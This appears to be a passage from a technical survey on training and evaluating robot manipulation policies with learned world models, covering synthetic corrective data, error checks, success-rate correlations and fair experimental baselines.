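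If a policy takes images as input, displacing the state requires generating the camera's view from the new position. *Diffusion Meets DAgger* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) does this for a camera mounted on a robot's hand. It uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise. The model takes a recorded image and a small camera movement, typically 2 to 4 centimetres, and generates the view after that movement.

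The program uses geometry to calculate the action label, which is the movement from the displaced position to the recorded positions that follow it. These positions are known, so an error in the diffusion model can spoil the image but doesn't change the label.

The choice of target position still matters. Suppose the expert's hand moves forward 1 centimetre per step, and the synthetic view is 2 centimetres ahead of the current position. If the target is the next recorded position, the label is a 1-centimetre move backward. Many such labels would teach the policy to retreat from the object. If the target is the third recorded position, the label is a 1-centimetre move forward. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell as the target moved later and levelled off at about three steps, so Zhang and colleagues used three.

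They tested the method on a physical robot arm that pushed an apple to a marked spot, with ten trials for each policy:

| Demonstrations | Cloning | With synthetic views |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 80% |
| 16 | 50% | 90% |
| 24 | 30% | 100% |

The policy trained on eight demonstrations and synthetic views did much better than the one cloned from 24 demonstrations. This is direct evidence that the synthetic views reduced the number of demonstrations needed, although ten trials give imprecise results, as cloning's drop from 50% to 30% with more data shows. In the runs with 8 and 16 demonstrations, the diffusion model also learned from 36 extra recordings of a person moving the gripper around and pushing the apple in various directions. Those recordings were probably easier to make because they didn't have to show the task being done well, but they still took human time.

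Extra recordings are not essential. Success was 80% with 24 demonstrations and a diffusion model trained only on them. On a cup-stacking task with 50 demonstrations and no extra recordings, synthetic views raised average success from 40% to 92%. On a shirt-hanging task with 55 demonstrations and 24 extra recordings, they raised it from 20% to 90%.

### Rearranging a whole demonstration

Small displacements do not help much if the cup is on the other side of the table. *Dream to Manipulate* (Barcellona, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2024) introduces DreMa, a method that moves the objects and the demonstration together. It uses video of the scene to reconstruct each object as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle, then loads the objects into a conventional physics simulator. DreMa therefore learns the scene's appearance and shape but not its dynamics.

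To make a new demonstration, DreMa rotates or shifts the objects and applies the same change to the expert's movements. If a cup and the reach towards it both turn by 90 degrees, the grasp should still work. But the robot's base stays where it is, so the robot may be unable to make the new movement. DreMa runs each new demonstration in the simulator and keeps it only if the objects end within 1.5 centimetres of where they should.

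On two simulated tasks, four or five demonstrations with rearranged copies worked about as well as 20 without them, a saving of at least three-quarters with no extra practice in the task. Across nine simulated tasks, average success rose from 16.0% to 25.1%. The best of three simpler methods, which varied only the images, reached 20.1%. Much of the gain therefore required changing the actions as well.

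Barcellona and colleagues also tested DreMa on a physical arm. With three demonstrations of pushing an object, success rose from 40% to 80% when the object was in a familiar area and from 10% to 60% when it was outside. With five demonstrations of picking up small shapes, success rose only from 30% to 35% in familiar positions and from 10% to 30% elsewhere. They suggest the policy had trouble recognising such small objects.

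The 1.5-centimetre check cannot detect errors in the simulator. When Barcellona and colleagues replayed real demonstrations in it, the objects' final positions differed from the real ones by about 1 centimetre in the best case and 5 in the worst. A rearranged demonstration can therefore pass the check and still fail on the real table. DreMa also could not handle objects that bend or have moving parts.

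### Filtered recoveries from a video model

More recent work uses video models to generate a complete recovery. WM-DAgger (2026) creates recovery trajectories around demonstrations and filters them. Wei, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XPACE*, apply the same idea to a humanoid robot built by XPENG Robotics. Their system was published in September 2026 and uses a shared network to choose actions and predict video. To create a recovery, it follows five steps:

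1. Choose a moment in an expert recording, and find the arm that moves most.
2. Plan a detour that moves that hand away from its position for 8 or 16 frames, then back along the same line.
3. Generate video of the detour with the world model.
4. Attach the rest of the real recording after the hand has returned.
5. Cut the clip so that it starts at the furthest point of the detour.

Without the cut in the last step, the policy would learn to make the mistake as well as to correct it, because it copies every action in the clip. The hand makes its detour at an angle of 90 to 150 degrees to the expert's next movement, so its return never goes against the direction of the task. This avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues solved by choosing a later target.

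This method plans the movement in advance, whereas VLAW trains the policy to imitate its own simulated successes. The model generates only the 16 or 32 frames of the detour, so its errors have little time to build up, and the long continuation comes from real data.

Wei and colleagues filter the clips with three measures of image similarity. On every measure, the image at the end of the recovery must be closer to the original expert image than the image at the furthest point, and must also pass a fixed threshold. The system ranks the remaining clips and keeps the best. The final training mixture was 8% recoveries and 92% original data.

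The table shows success in 20 real trials per task, before and after this extra training.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a banana in a basket | 80% | 90% |
| Pouring water | 50% | 95% |
| Handing over a cola | 55% | 75% |
| Average | 61.7% | 86.7% |

The average gain corresponds to 15 more successes in 60 trials, nine of them in pouring. It is unclear how much the recoveries contributed, because the later policy also had more training. A fair control would give the original policy the same amount of extra training on the original data alone. The comparison also did not include a policy trained on unfiltered recoveries, so it does not measure the effect of filtering. The results are also limited evidence about learning from few demonstrations, since the system used 5,000 hours of video of people and robots.

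The filter accepts a clip if the scene looks right again at the end, so it could miss cases where the real hand would have knocked something over, because the video model may still draw a familiar scene. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reported a similar bias towards familiar states. A team could check for this by running a sample of the planned detours on the robot and comparing the final images with the generated ones.

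### When a local correction is not enough

A policy can often recover in more than one good way. If a car has drifted directly behind an obstacle, steering 10 degrees left and steering 10 degrees right may both be safe. A policy trained to minimise squared error on a mixture of the two learns to average them and steer straight ahead. Generated examples can create this conflict even when the expert was consistent, for instance when backward routes to two parts of the path pass through the same state.

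One remedy is to choose every target by the same rule, so that nearby states get similar labels. Another is to use a policy that can represent several separate options, such as Diffusion Policy, which generates actions much as a diffusion model generates images. Zhang and colleagues trained a Diffusion Policy on 1,447 demonstrations of placing a cup on a saucer, with synthetic views added. In a new room with new cups, the policy succeeded in 16 of 25 trials, compared with 4 without the synthetic views. This shows that the two methods work together, but the experiment didn't test conflicting recoveries.

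Some mistakes have no local correction. If a robot tips a cup in the wrong place and spills coffee beans, moving the hand will not put them back. Zhang and colleagues note that their method assumes every generated state is recoverable, so it helps only by correcting the hand before the spill. Dropped objects cause a similar problem for XPACE. Its detours move one hand and then continue with the original recording, in which every object is still in its place, so they can teach the robot to correct a misplaced hand but not to retrieve a dropped bottle.

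Returning to the expert's path can also be the wrong goal. Ke and colleagues warn that corrective labels may confine the policy to a small set of familiar states and cause it to fail the task. For example, a robot that fails to grasp an object should try again, even though moving its empty hand back to the recorded path would bring it closer to the expert.

For mistakes like these, a person can choose the correction. In Hi-WM (2026), people correct the policy as it acts inside a world model. The corrections start from situations the policy reached, as in DAgger, and can include retrying a grasp or taking a different route. No robot has to move and nothing real can break, but the method again requires expert time. The expert also sees only what the model generates, so an error in the video can lead to a wrong correction.

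## Checking that the policy works outside the model

Success inside the learned model is weak evidence that a policy will work elsewhere, because a wrong prediction that misled the policy in training can also inflate its test score. A team can find many of the model's faults with little effort by comparing its predictions with real recordings. Testing the policy requires real trials, and enough of them to distinguish a good policy from one that succeeded by chance.

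### Errors over several steps

The first test compares the model's predictions with new real episodes from the current policy, including its failures. The team gives the model each episode's starting state and recorded actions, then checks its predictions against the recording after one step, five steps and so on, up to the length of a simulated rollout. The team should keep these episodes entirely out of the training data, because a model trained on steps 41 and 43 can estimate step 42 from them without having learned much about the dynamics.

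Models with the same one-step error can differ greatly when they predict further ahead. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, trained two versions of a model for a simulated arm that inserts a peg into a box. One was trained on 100,000 steps of expert behaviour, and the other on 100,000 steps with random noise added to the expert's actions. On new episodes from a different policy, both had a one-step error of 0.025. Ten steps ahead, the error was 0.342 for the model trained on expert data and 0.254 for the one trained on noisy actions.

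The ranking of video models can change as predictions get longer. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several models over 40 seconds of robot footage. SVD was closer to the real recordings than Cosmos 2.5 on all three measures for the first eight seconds, but worse on all three for the last eight. Its pixel accuracy fell from 14.1 to 6.9 decibels, while that of Cosmos fell only from 13.7 to 12.8.

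The choice of measure also matters. Ma and colleagues had people score generated episodes too, mainly on whether they succeeded or failed as the real ones did. Two common measures, background stability and texture stability, correlated negatively with these scores (−0.45 and −0.42). A frozen video does well on both measures even though it doesn't respond to any action.

When checking the model's predictions of success and failure, the team should count false alarms (successful runs predicted to fail) as well as false successes (failed runs predicted to succeed), which VLAW's first model produced. On one group of simulated tasks in *World Models Dream of Success*, a model predicted success for only 2.5% of failed runs, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successful runs. On another group, retraining with failures cut false successes from 80% to 30% and raised false alarms from 31% to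 38%. This was an improvement, because the chance that the model rated a random success above a random failure rose from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 74%.

### Whether predictions respond to actions

A model can predict recorded episodes well without learning what actions do. If an expert always brakes before a bend, the model can predict from the bend alone that the car will slow down. It may then predict the same slowdown when the policy accelerates.

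Gaggar and colleagues test for this by changing one action. They run a recorded sequence of actions from some state in the simulator, return to exactly the same state, alter the first action slightly and run the rest of the sequence again. The difference between the two outcomes is the real effect of the change, $\Delta$. Doing the same in the model gives the predicted effect, $\hat\Delta$. The score for a single change is

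$$AP=\frac{\|\hat\Delta-\Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|},$$

and the average gives more weight to changes with larger real effects. Suppose an extra degree of steering moves a car 10 centimetres to the left. A model that predicts 6 centimetres scores 0.4. One that ignores the action scores 1, and one that predicts 25 centimetres scores 1.5, which is worse than ignoring it. If the model always places the car 20 centimetres too far right, the error appears in both predictions and cancels, so the score isolates the response to the action.

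The table gives scores for the peg task and for pushing a cube, with 34,400 altered actions per task.

| Task | Steps ahead | Trained on expert data | Trained on noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Peg | 5 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Peg | 10 | 2.23 | 1.43 |
| Cube | 1 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Cube | 5 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Cube | 10 | 0.97 | 1.31 |

On the peg task, the two models with the same one-step error respond to actions very differently, and noise in the training data helps at every length. But by ten steps, both do worse than a model that ignores the change. On the cube task, the noisy data helps at five steps but hurts at one and ten. Part of each score comes from the method that converts the model's latent states into positions. Even perfect latent predictions would score 0.37 on the cube task at five steps, so 0.62 is closer to the best possible result than it looks.

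This test requires exact resets, which only a simulator allows, but a rougher version is possible on a physical robot. In *World Models Dream of Success*, the researchers took successful recordings of an arm moving a cup, altered the actions from a chosen moment, for instance by opening the gripper early, and ran the altered sequences on the arm to see which failed. A model trained only on successes predicted something closer to success for 27 of 30 failed sequences. Given a successful and a failed sequence from the same start, it rated the successful one higher in 67% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. After training on altered sequences that had been run on the arm, one model predicted something closer to success for 10 of 30 failed sequences and ranked every pair correctly.

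Adding failures to the training data may not be enough. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that current designs still struggle to learn the effects of actions from data rich in failures. The team should also check the objects, not only the robot, because a generated gripper can go exactly where the policy sends it while the cup stays on the table or vanishes. *HandWorldBench* (2026) compares 11 models that generate video of hands and finds that those that followed the intended hand pose more closely were, if anything, worse at predicting the progress of the task (a rank correlation of −0.35).

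### Whether disagreement warns of errors

MILO and CMIL penalise ensemble disagreement, and MACURA uses it to end rollouts. All three work only if disagreement is higher where the model's real errors are larger. The team can check this with the episodes from the first test. For each prediction, they record the disagreement and the real error, then divide the predictions into four equal groups from lowest to highest disagreement. If the average error rises across the groups, for example from 1 to 2, 4 and 9 centimetres, a penalty will fall mainly on bad predictions. If the averages are nearly equal, such as 4, 4, 5 and 4 centimetres, the penalty will restrict the policy without steering it away from the model's errors.

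Predictions one step ahead and ten steps ahead need separate checks, because pooling them can make disagreement look more informative than it is. The data should also include altered actions, since *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* found that disagreement was almost useless when actions were random.

The worst errors that came with low disagreement between the networks are worth examining one by one. If they all come from wet roads, for example, the networks may all be missing the same input, and training more networks of the same kind will not help.

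A predicted probability of success needs a similar check. About 80% of the runs that the model rates as about 80% likely to succeed should succeed in reality.

### Success in the model and in reality

The next test compares the policy's success rate inside the model with its success rate in real trials from the same starting points. Inside the model, the policy acts from recorded starting images, and a person or a vision-language model judges the resulting videos. Researchers have studied this method mostly as a way to evaluate robot policies with fewer resources.

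An early study, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), used the LIBERO simulator as the real environment and found that the model could both underestimate and overestimate success. A policy whose own runs had helped train the model succeeded 91% of the time on one group of tasks, but the model predicted 69%. With noise added to its actions, the policy succeeded only 9% of the time across all tasks, but the model predicted 50%. Quevedo and colleagues point out that the model still ranked the noisy versions correctly among themselves. It did not rank them correctly against the original. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the original policy succeeded 67% of the time, but the model predicted 42%, below the 50% it predicted for the noisy version. These estimates are imprecise, but the predictions missed a true difference of nearly 60 percentage points.

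Later results are better. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates in its model correlate highly with those on real robots, and that the model ranks different versions and sizes of a policy correctly. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a similar test of three policies in five world models, and notes that the same policy can take different actions in different models. A good result for one model may therefore not hold for another.

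Some reported correlations between predicted and real success rates are close to 1, the value at which all the points would lie on a straight line. In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of 0.94 on three real tasks, compared with 0.41 for a conventional simulator. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports 0.989 for eight policies on a public ranking of real robot performance.

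It is easy to read too much into such correlations when they are based on few policies, and WorldEval compared four. If the predicted and real scores of four policies were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely, so a value at least as high as WorldEval's lowest, 0.887, would occur about 6% of the time. WorldEval reported high correlations on three tasks, which is much better evidence than a high correlation on one.

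High correlations are also easier to get when the policies differ greatly or the comparison mixes easy and hard tasks. A team improving a policy usually chooses between similar versions on the same task. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this by comparing five policies on each of 20 simulated tasks, three of which were the same network trained on different amounts of data. The average correlation within a task ranged from −0.31 to 0.60 across seven world models. Repeating the trials in the simulator itself gave results that had a correlation of 0.94 with the first set, so chance does not explain the world models' low correlations.

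It also matters whether the policies choose their actions in response to the model's images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but the model received action sequences that the policies had already produced, so a wrong image could not lead a policy into a wrong action, as it can during practice in a model. In *RoboCoach* (2026), where the policies did respond to generated images, the correlation was 0.82, although the tasks and models also differed.

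Even a perfect correlation would not make the predicted rates correct, since it would stay perfect if the model added 20 percentage points to every policy. The results in *ProWorld* (2026) show why the fitted line is worth reporting. Over 12 combinations of policy and real task, training the model on failures raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95. But the line went from

$$\text{predicted}=0.76\times\text{real}+18.4\qquad\text{to}\qquad\text{predicted}=0.82\times\text{real}+10.5.$$

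The correction helps weak policies most. For a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, it lowers the predicted success rate from 26% to about 19%. *DreamTrue* (2026) also describes overestimation at low success rates, where ordinary models predicted that tasks would be completed after failed grasps. Its training method reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a simulator.

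A model can also predict the right success rate but get the causes of failure wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing it in 16%. One world model predicted 6% and 46%, so a team relying on it would have worked on placing instead of grasping. The models also failed to show how fragile a policy was. Turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut one policy's success from 100% to zero, but four of the seven models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

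A learned model is least reliable for evaluating a policy that was trained in it. The policies in WorldEval and WorldFailBench were not trained in the models used to evaluate them, so their training had not favoured behaviour that those models score too highly. WoVR's policies were trained in their model, and they could keep improving there while real success lagged behind. A second model, trained on separate data, gives a somewhat more independent score, though it may share some of the first one's errors.

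A better model does not guarantee a better policy. One system in *World Models Dream of Success* uses the same network to predict and to act. Retraining it on altered grasps gave the largest improvement in its response to changed actions, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 in 30 to 17 in 30. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) therefore tests a model's usefulness more directly by training a policy in the model and then running it in the original simulator. Success in a simulator does not guarantee success on a physical robot, so a policy meant for a robot still needs trials on one. The benchmark covers physical robots separately.

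### What 20 real trials can show

Suppose a policy succeeds in 14 of 20 real trials, and the model had predicted 80%. The observed rate is 70%, which looks like a disappointment. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p=0.7$ is the observed rate, $n=20$ is the number of trials and $z=1.96$. It runs from about 48% to 85%. The prediction of 80% is well inside, so these trials cannot refute it. A policy with a true rate of 80% would get 14 or fewer successes about one time in five. The trials do not confirm the prediction either, because the interval also includes a true rate of 50%.

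With 70 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78% and excludes 80%. Comparing two policies takes even more trials. A team needs nearly 300 of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 70% and 80%. Starting both policies from the same positions can reduce that number, since neither then benefits from easier starts.

Twenty trials are enough to expose severe model exploitation. If the policy succeeds only four times, the confidence interval for its success rate is about 8% to 42%, so a predicted success rate of 80% is clearly wrong. Twenty trials are less useful for showing that a policy is safe. Even if all 20 succeed, a failure rate of 16% is still inside the interval.

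Choosing the best of several versions by their test results adds another error. Suppose a team saves ten versions of a policy during training, all with a true success rate of 70%, and tests each 20 times. There is about a 68% chance that at least one succeeds 17 times or more, in which case the team would report a success rate of at least 85% for a policy no better than the others. Estimating the chosen version's success rate from a new set of trials removes this bias.

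### A fair test of data savings

A policy may work even if simulated practice did not improve it. To test whether the practice helped, a team can train four versions of the policy. Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $K$ is the number of real steps, including those used to train the model.

| Training | Demonstrations | Real steps | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned cloning | $N$ | 0 | None |
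| Practice without simulated data | $N$ | $K$ | None |
| The full method | $N$ | $K$ | Yes |
| Cloning with more demonstrations | $N$ plus those recorded in the time that practice takes | 0 | None |

Only the comparison between the second and third rows measures the value of simulated data. The second version should keep the learned model if the policy uses it to compress images, as in V-MAIL's comparison, and should be trained for as many updates as the full method. The network size, training time and other settings for cloning should be chosen as carefully as those for the new method. The last row shows whether the expert's time would have been better spent recording demonstrations.

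To measure the saving in demonstrations, the team varies $N$ and keeps $K$ fixed. If the full method reaches a given score with 10 demonstrations and practice without simulated data needs 20, the rollouts have halved the number required. To measure the saving in real interaction, the team keeps $N$ fixed and counts the real steps each method takes to reach the same score. MB-AIL's step counts were not tied to a common score in this way. Both comparisons need several training runs, because even a hundred trials of a single policy don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

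A comparison of data use should include the data used to train the model in advance. WorldEval evaluates policies rather than training them, but it illustrates how much data a comparison can leave out. The policies learned four of its tasks from 250 real demonstrations in total, while the world model trained on 1,400 real trajectories. Ma and colleagues' model used nearly 13,000 hours of video, including about 9,300 hours of robots at work. Counting only the last few demonstrations would make either model seem to need almost no data.

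Shared data can still be worth collecting because several tasks can use it. A set of 1,400 trajectories works out to 350 per task when four tasks share it, and 14 per task when 100 do. The clearest practice is to report task-specific and shared data separately, and to let the cloning baseline pretrain on the shared data if it can. Real trials used to pick settings or choose among saved policies should also count toward the total. Testing ten versions 20 times each takes 200 real episodes, which could be more than the method saved.

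### Tracing a failure to its cause

The same symptom can have more than one cause, so the table gives a check to make before changing anything.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High simulated success, low real success | The policy exploits model errors, or the success judge accepts failures | Replay real failures in the model, and compare the judge with human labels | Collecting failures, then rollout length and the uncertainty penalty |
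| Real success rises, then falls late in training | The policy has moved beyond the model's data | Compare the model's error on the newest and older episodes | Updating the model with current data, and limiting departures from the cloned policy |
| No gain over cloning, though real practice helps | The model is inaccurate, or rollouts miss the decisive moments | Measure error over several steps around those moments | Where rollouts start and how long they run |
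| No gain over cloning from any kind of practice | Cloning is already close to the expert, or the learned reward is poor | Compare cloning with the expert, and inspect the reward on real successes and failures | Whether to use a model at all, then the source of the reward |
| Predictions barely change with the action | The training data contain only the expert's choices | Alter single actions | Collecting noisy actions and failed attempts |
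| Large errors with low disagreement | The networks share a missing input or a gap in the data | Group the errors by situation | The model's inputs and the measure of uncertainty |
| Low simulated success, high real success | The model predicts too many failures | Count false alarms on real successes | The balance of successes and failures in the model's data |
| Good ordinary results, but failure after a small push | The policy has seen too few recoveries | Start real trials slightly off the expert's path | Corrective examples and exploration near the demonstrations |
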